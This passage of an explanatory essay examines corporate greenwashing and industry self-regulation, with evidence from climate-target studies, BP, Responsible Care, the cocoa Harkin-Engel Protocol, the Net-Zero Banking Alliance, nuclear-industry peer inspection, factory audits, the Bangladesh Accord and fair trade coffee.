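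The model omits things that matter in practice. Its companies can't lie or change their environmental conduct, and its activists follow a fixed rule instead of choosing their targets. Lyon and Maxwell cite suggestive evidence. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. This fits the prediction that companies with known risks disclose more under scrutiny, although a longer report can still be selective. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016), in which researchers summarise their worldwide study of selective disclosure, also concludes that scrutiny from civil society affects how much companies greenwash. Neither finding tests the more surprising prediction that pressure silences some of the better performers.

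### What became of the climate targets for 2020

Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public* reports that Lyon had expected greenwashing to decline and was surprised by its recent growth. Emissions targets may partly explain that growth. A company can be caught leaving something out of this year's emissions report, but nobody can check a promise for 2030 until years later, when other managers may be in charge.

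In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms that had reported emissions targets for 2020 to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from companies. They included only targets that spanned more than three years and covered more than 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

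By the firms' own reports, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 firms (31%) still reported to CDP, but stopped mentioning their targets before the outcomes were due, without having met them. In the energy industry, only two firms reported a miss, while about 39% stopped mentioning a target in this way.

Not every firm whose target disappeared would have missed it. Jiang and colleagues used emissions data to check the firms that had promised to cut their total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed their targets. More than a third had apparently dropped a target they were going to meet, and some firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But a new target can also hide the failure to meet an old one. Finnair's 2020 target was absent from its financial statements when the year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies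 are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new goals, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. A reader who saw only these goals would have thought the company was becoming more ambitious.

The missed targets got little attention. Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of only 3 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and no coverage of the targets that disappeared. Twelve firms issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. The researchers also found 78 sustainability reports from firms that had missed their targets, of which 26 acknowledged the failure.

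The firms that failed also suffered no measurable harm. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the firms that succeeded and found no significant difference in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a small effect. But firms had benefited when they first announced these targets, as their media sentiment and environmental ratings improved significantly.

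The three firms that did draw news coverage (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan) had all acknowledged the miss in their own reports. In the days around the coverage, FedEx's shares fell about 4% and Kraft Heinz's about 6%, adjusted for the market, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the penalty falls on the wrong companies. The activists in Lyon and Maxwell's model punish companies for hiding a failure, and these companies had disclosed theirs.

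Unexpectedly, targets disappeared more often in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a missed target would harm firms more there, so they preferred to let it disappear, which resembles the silence in Lyon and Maxwell's model. They also acknowledge that firms elsewhere may have reported successes less reliably. Missed and disappeared targets were both less common in countries with a freer press. These are correlations, and the data come from the firms themselves.

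The pandemic doesn't explain much of this. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, and the results were similar for firms in less affected industries. The sample probably makes companies in general look better than they are, because firms with 2020 targets had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP.

Campaigners have used the study to argue that the whole system is at fault. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account* cites it as evidence that companies win recognition for setting ambitious targets but face little scrutiny of whether they meet them. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that the number of net zero targets grew in 2025 despite political opposition and that rollbacks "remain the exception". Both can be right, because a company seldom needs to announce a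 rollback if it can stop mentioning the target.

### BP, 2000 to 2025

In 2000 BP adopted a green and yellow sunburst logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". Two years later, activists at the Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave it an award for "Best Greenwash". Lyon and Maxwell explain that the campaign highlighted BP's investments in renewable energy without mentioning its large programme of oil exploration. Exxon, then one of the loudest climate change sceptics, attracted less attention from activists, so BP's managers could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to promise nothing.

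In August 2020 BP went much further than a slogan. It said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030, and increase its low-carbon investment tenfold to about $5 billion a year. But the production target excluded BP's share of output from the Russian company Rosneft, and BP expected to achieve part of the cut by selling oil and gas fields. If the new owners kept the fields running, BP could meet its target without reducing the world's emissions, which would be means–ends decoupling.

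BP never got far enough to test this. In February 2023, after the most profitable year in its history, it reduced its planned production cut to 25%. Two years later, with shareholders unhappy that its returns trailed those of its rivals, BP dropped the cut and decided to increase production by 2030 instead. It planned to spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas and limit investment in low-carbon and other transition businesses to $1.5–2 billion a year.

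The term "greenwashing" fits BP's 2000 slogan better than its 2020 plan. BP published the plan, changed it publicly and explained the change to investors. Anyone comparing the plan with BP's practice in 2021 might have found little wrong, because the company was investing in renewable energy as promised. The plan was weak because BP's managers could rewrite it once oil became more profitable, and the people they answered to wanted them to.

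### When words come before deeds

Some researchers think observers are too quick to condemn a gap between words and deeds. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that announcing ideals a company doesn't yet meet can help it improve. They call such announcements about corporate social responsibility (CSR) "aspirational talk". Once a company has described itself as responsible, employees and campaigners can quote the description back to its managers to press for change. They couldn't do this if companies spoke only about what they had already achieved.

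Practitioners report something similar. Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* says that Lisa Koep interviewed people who work on corporate responsibility in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and that one executive called public statements a "commitment device". People whose job includes writing such statements have some interest in believing this. Still, Anthropic gave much the same reason for building its weapons filters.

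Haack and colleagues looked for this process among the banks that signed the Equator Principles. Campaigners had attacked four banks (ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB) over the projects they financed, and in June 2003 those four and six others launched the principles in response. By September 2011, 70 institutions had signed. One campaigner said that signing took little more than a press release.

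Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and other observers, and coded more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. In the early years, banks mostly talked about how many institutions had joined and why membership made business sense. Campaigners accused them of greenwashing. Between 2007 and 2010, the banks talked more about putting the principles into practice through training, internal procedures and public reporting, the subjects their critics had been raising. The researchers call this a "creeping commitment" and take it as tentative evidence that hypocrisy may be a passing stage.

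Their interviews suggest how it might work. Banks that had signed the principles needed specialists to apply them, and some of these specialists cared about the environment. They pressed for changes elsewhere in the bank and sometimes worked with outside campaigners. Several interviewees compared the principles to a Trojan horse. This part of the argument is the least documented, since the story appeared only twice in the public documents. Interviewees also described ways around the standard. A bank could put a project in a lower risk category or reclassify the loan as ordinary corporate finance, to which the principles didn't apply.

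Promises do not change practice by themselves. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) concedes that what follows a promise depends on how other people respond to it, which the speaker can't control. The Equator banks had two advantages: staff whose job was to apply the principles and, from 2004, monitoring by a network of campaign groups called BankTrack. Most of the companies that let their 2020 climate targets lapse had no comparable audience.

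Employees also need to be able to dispute aspirational talk. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, argues that managers who keep repeating an ideal mainly to persuade themselves and their staff create tensions, and that employees eventually disengage. It recommends communication that leaves room for open disagreement. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* examines a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability. The company's high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, which gave them more reason to see hypocrisy when practice fell short. Such employees may push the company to improve, become cynical, or leave.

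The strongest evidence against the optimistic view comes from the Equator case. While the banks were promising to do more, moderate campaigners softened their criticism and press coverage became more favourable. This could mean that the banks were improving, or equally that the promises had relieved the pressure on them before much had changed. One campaigner told Haack and colleagues that banks first resisted a demand and came back some years later with something similar but "very much watered down", such as a working group. When a third version of the principles was being drafted, BankTrack complained that the banks were still financing coal-fired power plants and tar sands.

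The banks' lending would help show whether they were gradually becoming committed to the principles or only talking to relieve pressure. If they were becoming committed, they should have rejected or altered more of the projects that campaigners opposed, and reclassified fewer loans to escape the rules. If the talk was only relieving pressure, criticism should have faded while lending stayed much the same. Haack and colleagues traced how the statements of banks and campaigners changed, but they could not determine from interviews and public documents which loans the banks would have made without the principles.

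## Self-regulation offered in place of law

The Equator banks made their promises mainly to answer campaigners. An industry that expects a new law has another reason to make promises, because people satisfied by them may stop pressing for the law. Economists call this pre-emption. It benefits the public and spares everyone a political fight if the industry delivers most of what the law would have required, but it leaves the public with neither the law nor the improvement if the industry delivers little.

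### How a pledge can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model pre-emption as a sequence of choices. Firms first decide how far to restrain themselves. Campaigners then decide whether to enter politics, which takes money and effort. If they do, they and the firms fight over how strict the law will be. Firms foresee this, so they look for the smallest voluntary restraint that will keep campaigners out of politics.

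Suppose a law is worth 100 to campaigners and campaigning for it costs 30. A successful campaign leaves them with 70, so a pledge that delivers about 70 is enough to keep them out of politics. If they are badly organised and campaigning costs 90, success leaves them with only 10, and a pledge that delivers about 10 is enough. The industry can therefore offer badly organised critics far less, even though the harm and the law are the same. It can also offer less when the campaign might fail. If a campaign costing 30 has an even chance of winning the law and otherwise brings nothing, it is worth 20 on average, and a pledge that delivers about 20 is enough to prevent it.

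In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, firms keep campaigners out of politics by regulating themselves in ways that leave the campaigners better off, rather than by making entry unprofitable, as a firm does to a rival in textbook models of competition. They find conditions in which both sides gain. They also find that American firms cut their toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which they use as a measure of the threat of regulation. Conservation groups can also press firms in other ways, so this finding is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it.

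In practice, pre-emption is less benign than the model suggests, for two reasons. First, the people who would benefit from a law often don't pay for the campaign to pass it. A child on a West African cocoa farm pays nothing for lobbying in Washington, so a pledge worth a tenth of the law is simply a loss to that child. Second, pledges tend to concern the future, so an industry can promise 70 and later deliver 10. If campaigners believe the promise, it can stop a campaign just as well as an honest one. By the time they discover the shortfall, the press may have lost interest and the bill's sponsors may have left office, so a campaign that once cost 30 may now cost 90.

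### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

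The codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, but set no emission levels. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a firm's membership, but had never done so over the codes.

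King and Lenox tested the programme with the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. By this measure, firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

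The second finding is weaker. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after 1990. The acceleration came from firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to these firms. Members' emissions also fell, but no faster than before, so the decline alone was not evidence that the programme worked.

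Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and relied on the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. In an example from their earlier working paper, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar non-members should show the effect of membership, as long as improvements at one plant do not make it cheaper to clean up another.

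"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" estimated that membership in the Responsible Care program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant in the sample was cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress. Its exact size is uncertain because the working paper version, which used a smaller sample, found no average change in pollution per employee in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

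There are two common explanations for these results. One is that poor performers joined for cover. A firm with a bad record looks more like its rivals once they all display the same logo, and after an accident it can say that it was following accepted practice. The other is that members had little to fear if they ignored the codes. The association expelled no one, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. The 2013 estimate supports the second explanation more than the first, because its method is meant to remove the effect of who joined. But cover could also affect a firm's performance after it joins, if its managers make less effort once public pressure eases.

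The programme seems to have worked better on accidents, which were the original reason for it. Between 1988 and 2001, membership appears to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the estimation method. An explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and impossible to hide, whereas routine emissions cost the owner little, so managers may have used the safety advice because it served their own interests.

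### What certification changed

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. If the industry had hoped the programme would prevent regulation, the programme had at most delayed it. The new version required outside auditors to certify every member from 2005, with first audits due by the end of 2007.

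The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, but did not require any particular level of emissions. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

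Andrew King, who co-wrote the original critical study, took a more favourable view of the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry responded constructively to the research by changing the programme's leadership, adding verification and designing a way to discipline members. He cites his own 2005 work, which suggests that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. Compulsory certification was only beginning that year. The later studies could examine several years of audits, so they should count for more on whether the audits worked.

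The chemical industry still uses this model of self-regulation. Chemical Processing reported in *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* that Canada's trade association agreed in February 2026 to make the American Responsible Care certification its members' only route to compliance.

### Cocoa and the Harkin-Engel Protocol

The chocolate industry's pledge is an unusually clear case of pre-emption because a bill was already moving through Congress. After press reports of trafficked children working on West African cocoa farms, the US House of Representatives voted in 2001 to give the Food and Drug Administration $250,000 to develop a label for chocolate made without child slave labour. The label would have shown shoppers which brands could not make that claim.

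No senator introduced a matching bill. *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production*, a report for Congress (Salaam-Blyther, Hanrahan and Cook, 2005), attributes this partly to an agreement that the industry negotiated after the House vote. The agreement, known as the Harkin-Engel Protocol after Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel, listed six steps, most of which involved statements, advisory groups and a new foundation. The last and hardest step was a certification system, due by 1 July 2005, to ensure that cocoa was grown and processed without the worst forms of child labour. In international law these include slavery, trafficking and hazardous work.

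The industry completed the first five steps and missed the deadline for the sixth. On the day it expired, Harkin and Engel expressed disappointment and accepted a new goal (*Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel*, 2005). The industry would set up a certification system covering half of the cocoa-growing areas of Ivory Coast and Ghana by July 2008, and spend more than $5 million a year on this and on programmes for farming families. Salaam-Blyther and her colleagues thought the two legislators might return to legislation if they judged that the industry had fallen short, but the legislators gave it three more years instead.

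By June 2008 the surveys covering half of the two countries' cocoa output were complete, but independent verification was running late. In a second joint statement with the industry, Harkin and Engel (2008) clarified that certification meant surveys of how many children were doing unacceptable work across a region. It was "not the same as product certification", in which auditors confirm how a particular product was made. The surveys could therefore inform shoppers about cocoa farming in Ghana, but not about the chocolate on the shelf, as the proposed label was meant to do. The new deadline for covering both countries in full was the end of 2010.

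In September 2010, before that deadline arrived, the parties adopted the *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol*, which aimed to reduce the worst forms of child labour in the two countries' cocoa sectors by 70% by 2020. This was an improvement in one respect, because the parties had previously promised a system and now promised a result. But the industry shared responsibility for that result with two African governments, foreign donors and others. The industry pledged $7 million over five years, less than the US Department of Labor's $10 million.

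NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, measured the outcome in a survey of the 2018–19 season, which it carried out for the Department of Labor and published in 2020. It estimated that 1.56 million children in the two countries were in child labour in cocoa, and that 95% of them did hazardous work such as clearing land or carrying heavy loads. Among farming households in cocoa areas, the share of children in child labour in cocoa had risen from 31% to 45% in ten years, and the share in hazardous cocoa work from 30% to 43%. A 70% fall would have brought the hazardous share down to 9%.

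The industry has a partial defence. *ICI technical summary of NORC Report*, published by the International Cocoa Initiative, the foundation set up under the protocol, notes that cocoa production rose by 62% over the decade and that many more households had begun to grow cocoa. Among households that already grew it, the share of children in child labour had been stable at about half since 2013–14. School attendance rose in both countries. In nine Ivorian communities that received several kinds of help at once, households were 28 percentage points less likely to have a child in hazardous work than households in similar communities that received none. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the industry's programmes may have worked where it paid for enough of them.

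Congress still made a poor bargain in 2001. Nobody can know whether a label would have reduced child labour, and some companies might have bought their cocoa elsewhere. But the industry avoided the label immediately, and 19 years later it still had not delivered the improvement it promised in exchange. Each new deadline also gave Harkin and Engel a greater stake in an agreement that carried their names.

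### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations, when many of them expected stricter climate rules. It began with 43 members and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050. They also agreed to set their first targets for 2030 within 18 months of joining, starting with the most polluting industries, and to report progress every year.

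*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used loan records from 19 European countries to examine the effect of banks' climate commitments. The largest banks, and those that already lent most to polluting industries, were the most likely to sign. Signing improved a bank's environmental rating. Signatories reduced lending to the industries they had targeted, but banks without a commitment reduced theirs by about as much. The signatories' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets of their own, which casts doubt on the banks' argument that they could do more good by keeping their clients and persuading them to change. The commitments were only a few years old, so the study cannot rule out a later effect.

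American politicians attacked the alliance for the opposite reason. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from six large US banks about their membership, and Republicans in Congress investigated climate alliances as possible cartels. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, accusing them of conspiring to reduce the supply of coal. Between early December and early January, as Donald Trump prepared to return to the presidency, all six banks left the alliance. Canadian and Japanese banks followed.

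The remaining members voted in April 2025 to loosen the requirement to align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway. In October the members voted to end the alliance as a membership body and leave its guidance available to any bank.

The timing suggests that political and legal pressure brought the alliance down, though most of the banks gave other reasons or none. Its opponents accused it of starving fossil fuel companies of credit, but the European loan records show little sign of that. If membership barely changed a bank's lending, the main benefit of staying was to its reputation, and by 2025 the legal risk could easily outweigh that benefit. The wish to pre-empt regulation also gives a firm a reason to keep its pledge only while it fears stricter rules. That reason weakened in the United States as the prospect of strict climate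 rules receded.

### Why the nuclear institute did better

The main counterexample is American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards, and all of them joined. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that the institute had made the plants much safer.

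Much of the institute's influence came from peer inspection. Teams that included experienced staff from other companies visited each plant every year or two, watched people work and graded it. The grades stayed confidential, but chief executives learned at a private annual meeting how their plants compared. An executive could dismiss a campaigner's complaint more easily than a low grade from engineers who ran the same kind of reactor. Responsible Care also held meetings, but its members graded themselves.

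A poor grade could also cost a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer considered the institute's assessments. The companies had good reason to care about one another's plants, because they believed that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States, which is the meaning of Rees's title. Federal law also required every reactor operator to contribute to the compensation if an accident at any plant exceeded that plant's insurance.

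The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that could close a plant. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had resisted the institute's criticism for years. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints about the management to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

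It is harder to say how much of the improvement the institute caused. The commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined the institute at about the same time, researchers have no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead. Rees's verdict therefore rests on a detailed account of how the institute changed managers' behaviour, without the kind of statistical test that Responsible Care failed. The institute also failed to prevent some dangerous lapses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the commission had noticed.

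The industry also had advantages that others may lack. It consisted of a few dozen companies, and most were regulated monopolies that did not compete for customers. They could share what they knew without helping a rival, and could often recover the cost of safety through their rates.

### When firms keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested what role regulators play in whether companies follow through on commitments to police themselves. The study covered American facilities in many industries that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to self-policing by joining a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

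Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that managers who volunteer tend to see compliance as their own responsibility, while managers who sign under threat are mainly trying to remove the threat. This complicates the pre-emption model, in which the threat of a law makes firms restrain themselves, because a threat may obtain a pledge but regular inspection matters more to whether the firm carries it out.

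The chocolate makers signed their agreement while a bill was before Congress, and no inspector had power over them afterwards. Short and Toffel's results suggest that self-regulation adopted under threat and without inspection is likely to fail. The nuclear companies also organised under threat, after Three Mile Island, but two sets of inspectors then visited their plants for decades. The comparison suggests that close inspection can make up for an industry's reluctance at the start, although two industries are too few to establish this.

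Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the firms that most needed to change. Heavy polluters were also overrepresented in Responsible Care.

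## Ethical sourcing, certification and who pays the auditor

The inspectors who helped American facilities keep their promises worked for regulators. Brands that buy clothes from Bangladesh or Pakistan can seldom count on such inspectors, because governments there employ few. Ethical sourcing means buying only from suppliers that meet certain labour or environmental standards, and brands mostly rely on private auditors to check which suppliers do. The supplier often pays for the audit, even though it has an interest in the result.

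### Nike and the first factory audits

In the early 1990s labour activists began to publicise pay and conditions in the Asian factories that made Nike's shoes. Nike did not own the factories, and its managers at first treated conditions there as the contractors' responsibility. In 1992 the company issued a code of conduct that its suppliers had to accept, with rules on child labour, pay, safety and other matters.

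Campaigners then asked who was checking, and in 1997 they obtained an audit that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had carried out for Nike at a Vietnamese shoe factory. The auditors reported that workers in parts of the plant were breathing toxic fumes at up to 177 times the legal limit. The next year Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that its products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He raised the minimum working age, promised to meet American air quality standards and agreed to let outside groups take part in monitoring.

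Other brands also moved from codes to audits, and some organisations then offered certificates and labels. A certificate such as SA8000, which dates from 1997, lets a factory show any buyer that it has passed an audit. A fair trade label goes on the product, where shoppers can see it. Each step was a response to a complaint about the one before, first that codes proved little without inspections, and then that the public learned nothing from brands' private audits.

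*Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analysed Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. It concluded that monitoring alone had achieved little, despite the staff and money Nike had put into it. Conditions had stayed the same or become worse at almost 80% of the suppliers. Suppliers did better in countries with stronger legal institutions, and conditions improved considerably where Nike also helped managers to schedule work and raise quality.

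A brand's scheduling can cause the violations its auditors record. If its buyers change an order late but keep the delivery date, the factory will probably make its staff work overtime. The auditor reports excessive hours and the factory promises to reduce them, but the next late change has the same effect. Better auditors would not have solved this form of means–ends decoupling, because Nike's own purchasing caused it.

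### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. The factory had received its SA8000 certificate on 20 August, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) notes that locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard, trapped some of the victims.

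Social Accountability International, a nonprofit, had written the standard for the certificate. Its *Q & A* (2012) explains that a separate agency oversaw the companies that issued certificates, and that one of these companies, the Italian firm RINA, had certified the factory. The Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour groups, reports that RINA had left the factory visit to a subcontractor.

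RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. That may be true of some of the equipment. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. RINA's explanation is less convincing for the barred windows, because bars are harder to remove for a day. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quotes a former head of the local industrial estate who blamed sabotage. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of arson, but arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out.

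A factory that wants an SA8000 certificate normally applies for it and pays the certifier. The certifier knows that a factory it fails may go elsewhere next time, and that a reputation for strictness could put off others. This arrangement gave the people judging Ali Enterprises a financial reason to pass it, though that does not prove anyone was lenient. The workers, who most needed an accurate report, had no say in choosing the auditor.

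The factory's payment of its auditor cannot fully explain the failure, because audits for its main customer, the German clothing retailer KiK, had not prevented the disaster either. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an independent third party audited the factory four times, the last in December 2011, until "no fire safety findings were left". The certificate may then have made matters worse. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* reports the argument that neither KiK nor the owners had an incentive to improve safety once the factory had official approval.

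The certifier also faced little penalty for being wrong. Survivors and labour groups filed a complaint against RINA in 2018 under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which rely on mediation. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that after months of talks, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits.

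### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had inspected labour conditions in at least two of the factories inside, but had not assessed whether the building was sound. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, but factory managers ordered their staff back to work.

Reporters and campaigners focused on the Western retailers that bought from factories in the building. Within weeks, many of them had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, chaired the Accord's governing committee, on which brands and unions had equal numbers of seats.

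The Accord differed from earlier audits mainly in who controlled the inspections and what followed them. Brands paid into a common fund according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, and an independent chief inspector used the money to send engineers to the factories. The Accord published the engineers' reports, the repairs each factory had to make, and its progress. If an owner could not afford the repairs, the brands had to make them affordable, for instance through loans or higher prices, though owners still paid for much of the work. If an owner refused to make them, the brands had to stop buying from the factory. A union that thought a brand was breaking the contract could take it to arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the result.

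The engineers inspected about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. By the Accord's own count, the factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections when the original contract ended in 2018. The unions also brought two arbitration cases against brands in 2016, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

How much of the improvement the Accord caused is harder to measure, because the government and a rival group of mostly North American retailers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, were inspecting factories over the same period. The best experimental evidence comes from the Alliance. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) reports a trial at 84 factories, some of which were randomly selected for buyers to begin enforcing a Bangladeshi law that requires worker safety committees. Compliance and measures of safety improved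 at the selected factories, without a significant loss of productivity. The gains came from the better-managed factories, which suggests that outside pressure does less where managers lack the ability to respond.

The Accord covered only factories that supplied its members, and it dealt with safety but not wages or most other labour rights. Its original inspections did not include boilers, and in 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory the Accord covered, killing 13 people. Brands also kept pressing for cheaper clothes. Mark Anner of Penn State University found in *Binding Power* (2018) that the prices they paid Bangladeshi suppliers had fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza, so factories had to pay for repairs while receiving less for each garment.

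In 2020 the Accord's work in Bangladesh passed to a new body on which factory owners also have seats. Critics feared this would weaken the inspections. Brands and unions have since signed successor agreements and extended the model to Pakistan, more than ten years after the fire in Karachi.

### Fair trade coffee and the weaker standard

Brands and unions both had to agree to change the Accord. The organisation that owns a label can usually change its standard alone, and may have reasons to make it easier to meet.

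Fair trade labelling of coffee began in the Netherlands in 1988. Roasters who used the label had to buy from democratically run cooperatives of small farmers, pay a guaranteed minimum price, add a premium for community projects and offer credit before the harvest. The first roasters to use the label typically bought all their coffee this way. Two large companies later took up fair trade coffee as a small part of their business. Starbucks agreed to sell some in 2000, shortly before campaigners planned to protest at its shops, and Nestlé launched a fair trade brand in Britain in 2005.

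Jaffee (2012), in *Weak Coffee*, describes the co-optation of the fair trade movement. Labelling bodies earned fees on the volume of coffee sold under their label, so one large company could bring in more money than dozens of committed small ones. Large buyers could therefore influence the rules without sitting on any committee. Jaffee argues that when a movement's main tool is a label, co-optation occurs mainly through the "weakening or dilution" of standards. For example, the guaranteed price rose so little over two decades that inflation eroded much of its value.

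The dispute split the movement in 2011. Fair Trade USA, the American labelling body, announced it would leave the international fair trade system at the end of that year and begin certifying coffee from large plantations, which the system excluded. Many cooperatives objected because they had created the market and would now have to compete with estates that could supply more coffee at lower cost. In May 2012 Equal Exchange, the oldest American fair trade coffee company, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging Green Mountain Coffee, the world's largest buyer of fair trade coffee, to drop Fair Trade USA (The Nation, *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee*).

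Fair Trade USA answered that the old rules left out the poorest people in the business. Many coffee workers own no land and cannot join a cooperative, and the international system already certified plantations that grew tea and bananas. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (2022), a study of Costa Rica by Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn, later found that certification raised farm owners' incomes but did not benefit unskilled workers. This supports Fair Trade USA's claim about who was left out, but it does not show that certifying plantations would have raised those workers' pay.

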